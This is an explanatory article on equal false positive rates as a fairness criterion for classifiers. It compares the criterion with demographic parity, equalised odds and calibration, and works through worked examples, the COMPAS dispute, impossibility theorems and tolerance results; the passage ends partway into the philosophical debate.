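# Equal false positive rates as a fairness constraint on repeated decisions

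## What equal false positive rates require, and how they differ from demographic parity and equalised odds

Equal false positive rates is a fairness criterion for decisions that sort people into two classes. It applies wherever an official or a computer program tries to single out people with some trait, such as undeclared income, a face on a police watch list or a likelihood of violent crime before trial. Every such system also singles out some people who do not have the trait, and these mistakes are called false positives. The criterion requires that people without the trait run the same risk of a false positive in every protected group (a race, a sex or another category that discrimination law covers).

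Equal false positive rates is one of several "group fairness" measures, which each compare some rate across groups. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces these measures to work since the 1960s on whether educational tests predict performance fairly. Present interest dates from 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts, had wrongly marked black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. In the same year, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalised odds, of which equal false positive rates is one half. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) named that half predictive equality.

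### Flags, true cases and cut-offs

In this section, a flag is the burdensome decision, which may be a tax investigation, detention before trial, a refused loan or a police match. A true case is anyone who has the trait. A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. The system can flag a true case (a true positive), miss a true case (a false negative), flag someone who is not a true case (a false positive) or leave that person alone (a true negative). A confusion matrix is a grid showing the count of each outcome.

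In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. A contains 400 true cases and B contains 200, so their base rates are 40% and 20%.

| | True cases | Not true cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flagged | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| A, not flagged | 100 | 480 | 580 |
| B, flagged | 150 | 160 | 310 |
| B, not flagged | 50 | 640 | 690 |

Reading down the columns gives the error rates. The true positive rate is the share of true cases that the system catches, which is 75% in both groups (300 of 400 in A and 150 of 200 in B). The remaining 25% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags, which is 20% in both groups (120 of 600 in A and 160 of 800 in B). Reading along the rows gives precision, also called positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Precision is 71% in A and 48%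 in B.

Rows and columns are easy to mix up, even in good reference works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry defines the false positive rate as the share of all flags that are mistaken. That is the false discovery rate, the complement of precision, which in the example is 29% in A and 52% in B. A reader who used the entry's definition would conclude that B has a much higher false positive rate than A, when the two rates are equal.

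Most systems give each person a risk score, often an estimate of the probability that the person is a true case, and flag everyone whose score reaches a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), gives the example of body mass index, where a threshold of 30 turns a measure of weight and height into a yes-or-no judgement about the risk of diabetes. Lowering a threshold catches more true cases but usually also flags more people who are not true cases. Unless the score perfectly separates true cases from everyone else, every threshold produces some errors.

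### The criterion and its tolerance

In symbols, equal false positive rates means

P(flag | not a true case, group A) = P(flag | not a true case, group B),

where P stands for probability and the upright bar reads "given that". What stands after the bar is what the criterion "conditions on", and most of the differences between fairness criteria come down to that. Here the true cases drop out of the calculation altogether. Corbett-Davies and colleagues put it in terms of bail: among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime on release, courts should detain the same proportion in every race. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as the perspective of "innocent" defendants. An innocent person in B can ask whether an innocent person in A stood a better chance of going home, and the answer does not depend on how the court treats the guilty.

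Exact equality almost never occurs in practice. Günlük and Lawless (2021), in *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification*, call it unrealistic to expect. They measure the unfairness of a rule by the largest gap between any two groups and put a ceiling on that gap. They write the formula out for false negative rates, but it carries over directly:

|FPR of group g − FPR of group h| ≤ γ, for every pair of groups g and h.

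Gamma (γ) is the tolerance, the largest difference allowed between the two groups' false positive rates. If A's rate is 20% and the tolerance is two percentage points, the system may flag between 144 and 176 of B's 800 non-cases. A limit on the difference is lenient when the rates are low. Rates of 1% and 3% are also two points apart, but non-cases in one group are then three times as likely to be flagged as those in the other. A limit on the ratio of the rates would prevent this. Hardt and colleagues cite a version of demographic parity that uses a ratio, based on the "80% rule" in the legal literature.

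Two groups can also have equal false positive rates while the rates differ between subgroups within them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact (2016)*, an early version of a much-cited paper by Alexandra Chouldechova, warns of this among defendants with different numbers of prior offences. Suppose A's 600 non-cases divide evenly into younger and older people, and the system flags 105 of the young (35%) and 15 of the old (5%). The rate for A as a whole would still be 20%. The criterion therefore has no definite meaning until somebody decides how finely to divide the groups.

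Calculating the false positive rate also requires each person's true outcome, and official records often hold only a substitute. Studies of bail, for example, commonly use re-arrest in place of crime. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a group whose members are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct will look more criminal in such data. The count of people who committed no crime, which is used to calculate the false positive rate, will then be wrong for that group in particular.

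### Demographic parity

Demographic parity conditions only on the group. It requires P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B), so the same share of each group must be flagged, regardless of who the true cases are. The example fails this requirement because 42% of one group is flagged and 31% of the other.

Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as they select the same percentage of each. Second, where base rates differ, even a flawless system violates it. A system that flagged all 400 true cases in A, all 200 in B and nobody else would fail, although its false positive rate would be zero in both groups.

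Demographic parity and equal false positive rates can hold together if the operator accepts that the system will catch a smaller share of true cases in A than in B. Suppose the system reaches parity by keeping its 420 flags in A and raising B to 420. At most 200 of the people flagged in B can be true cases, so at least 220 are not, and B's false positive rate rises to 27.5% or more. If the system instead flags 310 people in each group, it can hold both false positive rates at 20%, but it then catches only 190 of A's 400 true cases, down from 300. Requiring equal true positive rates as well would force the true positive rate down to the false positive rate, at which point a flag carries no information. Mitchell and colleagues report the general result, proved by Barocas and co-authors, that with unequal base rates, demographic parity and equalised odds are compatible only for a useless predictor.

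The best argument for demographic parity is that the outcome data may be unreliable. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine learning fairness notions*, recommend it in such cases. In their example, criminal risk, police concentrate on minority districts, so arrests overstate the true difference in crime. Without a way to measure the excess, they think it safest to treat the groups alike. Chouldechova (2017), in the revised *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds demographic parity hard to motivate for predicting reoffending and sets it aside. The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust arrest records. People who believe the gap between 40% and 20% is real will find demographic parity wasteful, while those who think policing produced it have little reason to care about error rates computed from the same records. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact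 in Supervised Learning*, adds the case where the gap is real but past mistreatment caused it, so present base rates may be a poor guide to what people deserve.

### Equalised odds and its two halves

Equalised odds requires both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues state it as a form of independence, in which once we know whether somebody is a true case, learning their group should not change our estimate of their chance of being flagged. The example meets this requirement because both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 75%.

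It passes although A receives 110 more flags than B, because the difference comes entirely from the base rates. A has 200 more true cases than B, which at 75% yields 150 more correct flags, and 200 fewer non-cases, which at 20% yields 40 fewer mistaken ones. Equalised odds permits only differences that come from base rates. That makes it more compatible with accurate prediction than demographic parity, but less useful for narrowing the gap between groups. Makhlouf and colleagues give a hiring example, in which the decision is a benefit. Sixteen of 20 men are qualified, as are two of 20 women. An employer with nine jobs can satisfy equalised odds by hiring eight of the qualified men and one of the qualified women.

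Equalised odds does not guarantee the same overall accuracy in every group. Makhlouf and colleagues state as a proposition that it does, but this is false when base rates differ. In the example, the system decides correctly for 780 people in A and 790 in B. The difference is small only because the system is about as accurate for true cases (75%) as for everyone else (80%).

Equalised odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, but either can be required alone. Requiring only equal true positive rates is called equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a weaker constraint that leaves more room for accurate decisions. Using just one of the two requirements makes sense when one kind of error matters much more than the other, and Makhlouf and colleagues base the choice on how the decision affects people. They recommend equal false positive rates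 for dismissals, criminal risk assessment and, above all, face recognition in police work, where a false match turns an innocent passer-by into a suspect. They also consider releasing a guilty person a less critical mistake than jailing an innocent one. By contrast, Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. Those estimates measure overall cost, though, and an error with a low overall cost can still fall unfairly on one group.

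### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity conditions on the system's flag instead of on whether someone is a true case. It requires equal precision, P(true case | flag, group A) = P(true case | flag, group B), and so concerns only the people whom the system has flagged. The example fails this criterion, with precision of 71% in one group and 48% in the other. Mitchell and colleagues associate predictive parity with the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who knows at the time whom the system flagged but not who the true cases are. Precision is useful to a police officer with a list of matches, while somebody wrongly on the list has more reason to ask about the false positive rate.

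Calibration within groups concerns the scores behind the flags. In the strict form that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use, 40% of the people in A with a score of 0.4 must be true cases, likewise 40% of those in B, and so on for every score. Chouldechova's looser form requires only that the share at each score be the same in both groups. Suppose the flags in the example come from a score with four possible values and a cut-off at 0.4:

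| Score | People in A (true cases) | People in B (true cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 330 (264) | 65 (52) |
| 0.4 | 90 (36) | 245 (98) |
| 0.2 | 500 (100) | 250 (50) |
| 0 | 80 (0) | 440 (0) |

This score satisfies the strict form because in both groups 80% of the people who score 0.8 are true cases, and the other rows match in the same way. Precision still differs, because most of A's flagged people score 0.8 and most of B's score 0.4. Chouldechova warns that calibrated scores can fail predictive parity when scores are distributed differently in the two groups.

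The same table shows how much equal false positive rates can depend on the cut-off. With the cut-off raised to 0.8, the system flags 66 of A's 600 non-cases (11%) but only 13 of B's 800 (under 2%). Hardt and colleagues note that the rates stay equal at every cut-off if the score itself satisfies equalised odds, but this score does not. Kleinberg and colleagues use averages instead of cut-offs. Their counterpart to equal false positive rates, "balance for the negative class", requires that people who are not true cases receive the same average score in each group. Here the averages are about 0.26 in A and 0.14 in B, so a system can have equal false positive rates at one cut-off without meeting this condition.

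### When only equal false positive rates survives

Suppose the system now gets worse at finding true cases in B. It catches 100 of the 200 instead of 150, and it still flags 160 of the 800 others. Nothing changes in A.

| Criterion | Compares | Among | At first (A, B) | After the change (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share flagged | everybody | 42%, 31%: fails | 42%, 26%: fails |
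| Equal false positive rates | share flagged | people who are not true cases | 20%, 20%: holds | 20%, 20%: holds |
| Equal opportunity | share flagged | true cases | 75%, 75%: holds | 75%, 50%: fails |
| Equalised odds | share flagged | each of those two sets of people separately | holds | fails |
| Predictive parity | share of true cases | flagged people | 71%, 48%: fails | 71%, 38%: fails |

The system now misses half the true cases in B, and more than three in five of its flags there are mistakes. Neither problem affects whether false positive rates are equal, because that criterion measures only an innocent person's risk of being flagged, which is unchanged in B.

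Worse systems can also have equal false positive rates. Flagging everybody gives both groups a false positive rate of 100%, flagging nobody gives both 0%, and flagging by coin toss gives both 50%. Hardt and colleagues mention constant rules of this kind as trivial ways to satisfy even equalised odds. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary lender with two rules, one that accepts every woman and refuses every man, and one that does the reverse. Each rule is as discriminatory as possible, but a lender who picks between them at random for each applicant is in effect tossing a coin, so both error rates are the same for men and women.

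Those rules are equally useless for both groups, but equal false positive rates also allow a system to be useful in one group and useless in the other. The system could keep its careful procedure in A and flag a random fifth of B, which would catch 40 of B's 200 true cases and wrongly flag 160 of the rest. It could even flag those 160 and none of the true cases. Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity for allowing this kind of carelessness. Equalised odds prevents it, but equal false positive rates alone do not.

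For this reason researchers usually treat the criterion as a constraint rather than a goal. Among the rules that satisfy it, they choose the one that does best by some other measure. Corbett-Davies and colleagues maximise public safety minus the cost of detention, while Hardt and colleagues minimise the expected loss from wrong predictions.

### What counts as "positive"

In statistics, a positive result is one that finds what the test is looking for, good or bad. Much of the literature on lending and hiring follows ordinary speech and uses "positive" for the favourable decision, the loan or the job. If "positive" means refusal, a false positive is a creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns away. If it means approval, that applicant is a false negative, and a false positive is a defaulter who gets the loan.

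Which outcome counts as positive varies between papers and sometimes within one. Mitchell and colleagues, whose catalogue aims to organise the field's terms, code detention as 1 in their bail example and a granted loan as 1 in their lending example, but some pages later they use people who received loans as an example of decision 0. *AI Fairness in Practice (2024)* describes a true positive as the correct detection of a condition, then explains parity of true positives as an equal chance of an advantageous outcome for qualified people.

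The name "equal opportunity" is the most ambiguous. Hardt and colleagues defined it for benefits such as loans, requiring that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan in every group. Applied to bail, with release as the positive decision, their definition requires that defendants who would not reoffend have the same chance of release in every group. Those defendants then also have the same chance of detention, so the same requirement is called equal false positive rates when detention is the positive decision. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models (2022)* uses "equality of opportunity" for equal true positive rates in one definition and for equal true and false positive rates in another.

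Bechavod and colleagues apply the name to equality of either error rate, and concentrate on false positives. But their positive decision is to grant the loan, the job or release from prison, so a false positive in their paper is a person who escapes a warranted flag. If a false positive instead means a mistaken flag, equal false positive rates are what they call equal false negative rates. The difference matters little for their mathematics, since they state that analogous results hold for both rates, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know which people the guarantee protects.

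"Predictive equality" and "predictive parity" are also easy to confuse. Predictive equality means equal false positive rates, while predictive parity means equal precision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues added a footnote distinguishing the two.

Whether a flag is a burden depends on the action that follows it, and the same score could lead to help or harm. Chouldechova mentions the PCRA, a risk score in the American federal courts that is meant to direct risk-reduction efforts to the people who need them most, so a high score may bring help. Makhlouf and colleagues class child-protection screening among the cases where false alarms are harmful, because an alarm can send a child to foster care. Later they call a false alarm the lesser error, because it leads only to a useless intervention.

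### Decisions one after another

All of these definitions describe a single batch of decisions made by one fixed rule, with the truth about everyone available afterwards, whereas courts, banks and police forces decide cases as they arrive. Mitchell and colleagues list simultaneous evaluation among the assumptions most work in the field makes, and Makhlouf and colleagues explicitly exclude sequential decisions from their survey.

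When decisions repeat, a requirement of equal false positive rates needs to specify a period of time. Suppose the lender with two discriminatory rules tosses its coin once each morning instead of once for each applicant. Over a year the two rates would probably be close, but on any given day the lender would refuse every man or every woman. The requirement therefore differs depending on whether it applies to each decision or only to the running average.

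Many systems also revise their rules as results come in. Bechavod and colleagues require such a system to keep the true gap between the groups' error rates within a tolerance in every round, including the early ones, when it has almost no data on either group. They measure its performance by regret, the extra errors it makes compared with the best fixed rule that meets the constraint. Their algorithm starts by approving everybody, which equalises the error rates exactly while it gathers data.

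Outcomes may also be missing, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If the example were about bail, the court would release 580 people in A and eventually learn that 480 of them stayed out of trouble. It would never learn which of the 420 people it detained were the 120 false positives. Police patrols have the opposite problem, because they discover unreported crime only in the places they visit. Calculating the false positive rate requires counting both the flagged and the unflagged non-cases, but the court lacks the first count and the police lack the second.

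Decisions can change the people they concern. Barocas and colleagues point out that the standard theory treats a population as a fixed distribution that predictions cannot alter. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Harcourt showing that if people change their behaviour in response to their chance of being flagged, decisions based on prediction can leave society worse off. Help can distort the false positive count as much as punishment can. If a college flags a student as likely to drop out, and the student stays because of the tutoring that follows, the prediction counts as a false positive.

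## Why equal false positive rates conflict with equal precision and calibration

COMPAS, the tool behind the 2016 controversy, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that it uses more than 100 factors, including age and sex. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. The tool was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but its false positive rate was almost twice as high for black defendants, and it more often marked white reoffenders as low risk.

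Chouldechova reanalysed 6,150 of these defendants, counting a score of 5 or more as a flag. Her regression implies false positive rates of about 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. She then imagines a rule that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences were one year and no time, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

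Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. It showed that precision was about the same for both races, so a flag was about as likely to be correct for one as for the other. Flores and co-authors, in a separate reply, showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's analysis supports both claims, at least approximately, and also confirms ProPublica's finding.

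ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right because they divided the same mistakes by different totals. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Out of 1,000 defendants in each group, 490 black defendants and 610 white defendants did not reoffend, and COMPAS flagged about 220 and 143 of them, respectively. ProPublica divided these false flags by the number of defendants who did not reoffend, so it compared 220 out of 490 with 143 out of 610. Northpointe divided them by all flags. Because COMPAS also made more correct flags among black defendants, the share of flags that were mistaken was similar for both groups.

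### The equation behind the dispute

Chouldechova showed that this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p. The system correctly flags TPR × pN people and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p)N. With a precision of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Therefore

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV) / PPV,

which rearranges to

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

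The first factor is the odds that a member of the group is a true case. In groups A and B, with 1,000 people each and base rates of 40% and 20%, the odds are 2/3 and 1/4. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, A's false positive rate must be 8/3 times B's, however good or bad the system is. An operator can equalise any two of the three rates, and the third then has to differ:

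| What the operator equalises | What differs | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (60%) and TPR (75%) | FPR | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FPR (20%) and TPR (75%) | precision | 71% | 48% |
| FPR (13.3%) and precision (60%) | TPR | 30% | 80% |

Equal false positive rates and equal precision are compatible only if the system catches a much larger share of true cases in one group than in the other. In the last row, it flags 200 people in A, 120 of them correctly, and about 267 in B, 160 of them correctly. A's true positive rate must be three-eighths of B's. Since B's cannot exceed 100%, A's cannot exceed 37.5%, so the system must miss at least five out of eight true cases in A.

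COMPAS had a precision of 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates from the same equation that if black defendants had the same precision and false positive rate as white defendants, COMPAS would miss around 70% of black reoffenders, compared with roughly 47% of white ones. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let precision differ, for example by setting a different cut-off for each race. By her equation, precision for black defendants would then have to be about 70% for both error rates to match those for white defendants.

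An exception to this result occurs when the system never flags a non-case, which is a weaker condition than perfect prediction, the exception writers usually give. Precision is then 100% and both false positive rates are zero, whatever the base rates, so a system that caught half the true cases in each group could satisfy all three equalities. So could a system whose every flag was wrong, since precision and the true positive rate would both be zero. The base rates are also fixed in the equation, although people may change their behaviour in response to the decisions.

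### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for non-cases in both groups, and the same average score for true cases in both groups. All three can hold together only if the available information predicts every outcome perfectly or the base rates are equal. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, though they concede that this is not very informative.

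The proof is short. Calibration means that among people with a score of 0.4, the scores add up to the number of true cases, and the same holds at every other score. All the scores in a group therefore add up to its number of true cases. Let x be the average score of non-cases and y the average score of true cases, with both averages the same in the two groups. Then

600x + 400y = 400 in group A,

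800x + 200y = 200 in group B.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges as well as software.

It also covers yes-or-no decisions if each flag or non-flag is treated as a score equal to the share of true cases among the people who receive it. Calibration applies to everyone, while equal precision applies only to the people flagged. The system that catches half the true cases and makes no false flags therefore has equal precision but isn't calibrated, because 25% of the people it doesn't flag in A are true cases, compared with only 11% in B.

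Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether a calibrated score could satisfy just the condition that resembles equal false positive rates. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show that it sometimes can. They call the average score of non-cases the "generalised" false positive rate. If this rate is lower in one group, an operator can raise it by picking people in that group at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated but become less informative. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no method equalises the rates with fewer errors unless someone finds a better score for the other group. They are uneasy about this solution because it makes predictions worse for randomly chosen members of one group.

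Even this is not always possible. Suppose non-cases have an average score of 0.26 in A and 0.14 in B. The least informative calibrated score for B gives everybody 0.2, so the average for B's non-cases cannot rise to A's 0.26. If better data lowered A's average to 0.18, the operator could raise B's average to match it, but only by replacing the scores of about two-thirds of the people in B with 0.2.

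Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle in the COMPAS data, where matching the generalised false positive rates would have required scores worse than the base rate alone. When predicting high incomes from census data, they could equalise false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. The adjustment did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where they equalised a weighted sum of the two errors and the two age groups nearly matched from the start. Whether calibration or equal error rates matter more is a moral question, and Pleiss and colleagues conclude that practitioners may often do better to choose one than to pursue a weakened version of both.

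### Calibrated scores can still produce equal false positive rates

The results for average scores do not prevent a calibrated score from producing flags with equal false positive rates, because a cut-off discards most of the information in the score. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, credit Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) with reconciling calibration and equal error rates by applying calibration to the score and equal error rates to the decision. The four-value score that illustrated calibration for A and B in the previous section is an example. With the cut-off at 0.4, the two groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, but their precision differs, as Chouldechova's equation requires.

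Real scores rarely behave like this. In *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Camp (2025) considers calibrated scores for which the ratio of A's members to B's rises steadily with the score. He proves that if both groups face the same cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate, unless the cut-off flags everybody or nobody. The four-value score doesn't meet his condition, because A outnumbers B at 0.2 and 0.8 but not at 0.4. Camp checked the COMPAS scores and found that the ratio of black to white defendants does rise as the theorem requires.

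Camp also puts a lower limit on the gaps in error rates. If the base rate is 40% in group A and 20% in group B, either B's false negative rate is at least twice A's, or A's false positive rate is at least a third higher than B's. The only ways to avoid this limit are to use separate cut-offs, a different score or some randomness in the decision.

### An equation for the size of the gaps

The theorems establish that some gap must exist, but not how large it must be. Elzayn and Goldin derive an equation that adds the gaps up. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the two groups pooled together, so it may be miscalibrated in each group separately. For yes-or-no outcomes the equation is

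imbalance among non-cases + imbalance among true cases + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share.

The imbalance among non-cases is the average score of A's non-cases minus that of B's, multiplied by a weight. The weight is the non-cases' share of the whole population times s(1 − s), where s is the fraction of non-cases who belong to A. The weight is largest when non-cases are common and evenly split between the groups. The imbalance among true cases is calculated the same way. Miscalibration is the difference, at each score, between the proportions of A's and B's members who are true cases, summed over all scores with similar weights.

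On the right, mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a true case and 0 for a non-case. The difference in group share is the fraction of true cases who belong to A minus the fraction of non-cases who do. It is zero when base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the product the "total unfairness budget". For the four-value score, the sum works out as follows:

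| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance among non-cases | (0.2573 − 0.1365) × 0.1714 | 0.0207 |
| Imbalance among true cases | (0.614 − 0.454) × 0.0667 | 0.0107 |
| Miscalibration | the score is calibrated in each group | 0 |
| Total | | 0.0314 |
| Mean squared error × difference in group share | 0.1318 × (0.667 − 0.429) | 0.0314 |

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows at once. If all three terms on the left are zero, either the error is zero or the groups have equal base rates.

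Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for flags, which uses the gaps between groups in the false positive rate, the true positive rate, precision and the share of true cases among unflagged people. With the cut-off at 0.4, both error rates are equal across groups and the total is 0.0363. A precision gap of 23 percentage points accounts for 0.0205 of this. The rest comes from the gap among unflagged people, of whom 17% are true cases in A and 7% in B. The total is larger than before because a flag predicts less accurately than the score it is based on.

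An operator who equalizes false positive rates without improving accuracy therefore moves the gap elsewhere. If the adjustment also makes predictions worse, the total grows. Better prediction shrinks the total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements. But a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small, because the terms have signs, and a large gap against A could nearly cancel a large gap against B.

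Their experiments used four standard datasets: COMPAS, American census incomes, German credit applications and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. In the first experiment, they trained four kinds of model on more and more features. The measured total closely followed the equation and fell as accuracy improved. Since the equation is a theorem, the match mainly shows that its terms can be estimated well from samples of ordinary size.

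The second, more informative experiment tested methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, including one aimed at equal false positive rates. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another, and they usually lost accuracy, which raised the total. In the COMPAS data, a penalty on the imbalance among true cases increased the imbalance among non-cases until it changed direction.

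### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair in their sense. They treat a criterion as a comparison between two groups' averages of some quantity, such as an indicator for having a score above 0.4. If the groups' data differ at all, any finite list of equal comparisons leaves out at least one that is unequal. An auditor who responds to these conflicts by checking more criteria and accepting a system that passes most of them therefore hasn't shown that the system is fair in this sense.

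The proof represents the whole difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the arrow's length in one direction. If every criterion on the list is zero, the arrow is at right angles to all of them but still has some length, so a criterion that points along the arrow detects it. Comparisons of false positive rates cover only non-cases. With the four-value score, these rates are equal at a cut-off of 0.4 but far apart at 0.8. When a score can take infinitely many values, the rates can be equal at any finite number of tested cut-offs and still differ widely at another.

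Unlike the earlier impossibility results, this holds even when base rates are equal. Smola and Smola recover the earlier results by considering a list long enough to leave no gaps. An infinite list can guarantee that scores have the same distribution in both groups, that they have the same distribution in both groups among true cases and among non-cases, or that a given score implies the same probability of being a true case in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can have any two of these properties.

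The theorem is correct, but it proves less about fairness than its name suggests. It counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, including ones nobody would object to. Smola and Smola acknowledge that an auditor who cares about a limited set of comparisons can check them all. The worst case also seems far from typical. When they satisfied the best criteria one at a time on the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two criteria.

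### Do small tolerances dissolve the conflict?

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the conflict matters much less in practice because practitioners seldom need exact equality. They rounded each rate to a whole percentage point and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that satisfy Chouldechova's equation in both groups. They found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates, when these three measures had to match exactly across groups, and 199,314 when the measures could differ by up to ten percentage points.

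They then used five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census surveys. These gave 32 pairings of an outcome with a protected attribute. For each pairing, they looked for a list of people on which all three rates were nearly equal across groups without any loss of precision. They found such a list, for at least one list length, in 29 of the 32 pairings. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite this as evidence that the theory often overstates practical trade-offs, though they report 18 datasets rather than five.

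The experiment by Bell and colleagues shows only that a fair list exists. Their optimisation program used everyone's true outcome to choose the lists, and a model that has to predict the outcomes may not be able to find a fair one. They acknowledge this and leave the search for models that can to future work.

The arithmetic supports them when base rates differ moderately. At COMPAS's base rates of 51% and 39%, with the figures for white defendants unchanged, flags for black defendants could have a precision of 64%, a true positive rate of 48% and a false positive rate of 28%. These figures satisfy Chouldechova's equation, and each is within five points of the white figure. This is consistent with the approximate version of their theorem that Kleinberg and colleagues also proved. Under that version, as the allowed gaps shrink towards zero, either the base rates must approach equality or prediction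 must approach perfection, but the theorem as stated does not specify how close either must be for a tolerance of five points.

When base rates differ more widely, a tolerance of five points helps mainly those who can already predict well. Suppose the base rates are 40% in A and 20% in B, and the system catches 70% of true cases in A and 75% in B. Keeping the gaps in false positive rates and precision within five points then requires precision of at least about 81% in A and 76% in B. The requirement is similar for scores. Under Elzayn and Goldin's equation, the gaps in average scores and calibration can all stay within five points only if the mean squared error is about 0.10 or less. The four-value score has an error of 0.13, and giving everybody the overall base rate of 30% produces an error of 0.21, so both exceed that limit.

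Another way to meet the tolerance is to flag very few people. If the system flags 80 people in A and 40 in B, and half the flags in each group are correct, precision is 50% and the true positive rate is 10% in both. The false positive rates are 6.7% and 2.5%, a difference of less than five points. But a non-case in A is still 8/3 times as likely to be flagged as a non-case in B, the same ratio as with a long list. Bell and colleagues present short lists as favourable to fairness, partly because precision is higher at the top of a ranking. In their diabetes data, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, only lists of 5% to 10% of the patients worked. With precision capped at 70%, such a list includes at most about 11% of the people at risk.

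The percentage-point gap in base rates is also a poor predictor of when tolerances will help. Bell and colleagues found no suitable list for a German exam on which rural and urban pupils' rates differed by 18 points (27% and 9%). They found many suitable lists for long commutes, where the largest gap between racial groups was 21 points (69% and 49%). Chouldechova's equation depends on odds, which differ by a factor of 3.9 in the exam data and 2.4 in the commuting data.

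Finally, a single cut-off may not be able to achieve a combination of rates that satisfies the equation. By Camp's lower limit, if white defendants' error rates stayed the same, a calibrated score of the COMPAS type would leave a gap of nearly six points in false positive rates or eleven points in false negative rates. Keeping both gaps within five points would require a different cut-off for each race.

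## Whether unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves

If a court sets a separate cut-off for each race, it will detain one defendant and release another with the same estimated risk because of their race. Whether this remedies an injustice or creates one depends on whether unequal false positive rates are themselves unfair. The argument that they are has four premises:

1. A wrongful flag harms the person who receives it.
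2. People who are not true cases have an equal claim to be spared that harm.
3. Membership of a protected group should not change such a person's chance of suffering it.
4. A group's false positive rate is that chance for each of its members who is not a true case.

If all four premises are true, a system with unequal false positive rates is unfair to the group with the higher rate. Critics dispute premise 4 most, although it looks like a mere definition.

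### The strongest defences

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes belief from action. Precision and calibration indicate how far an official should believe a score. Fairness mostly concerns what the official then does, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Airport security accepts many false alarms because a missed terrorist can kill people. Criminal courts put more weight on avoiding false convictions, following the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court would plainly be discriminating if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but convicted black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. Hellman argues that applying Blackstone's ratio only to white defendants would be another form of the same wrong.

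Hellman's test therefore compares each group's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate. By ProPublica's figures, the ratio for COMPAS was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. But two groups can have equal ratios and unequal false positive rates. A system with false positive and false negative rates of 10% and 20% in one group and 20% and 40% in another would pass, although innocent people in the second group are twice as likely to be flagged. Hellman also treats unequal ratios as grounds for suspicion, not as unfair in themselves, so she does not reach the argument's conclusion.

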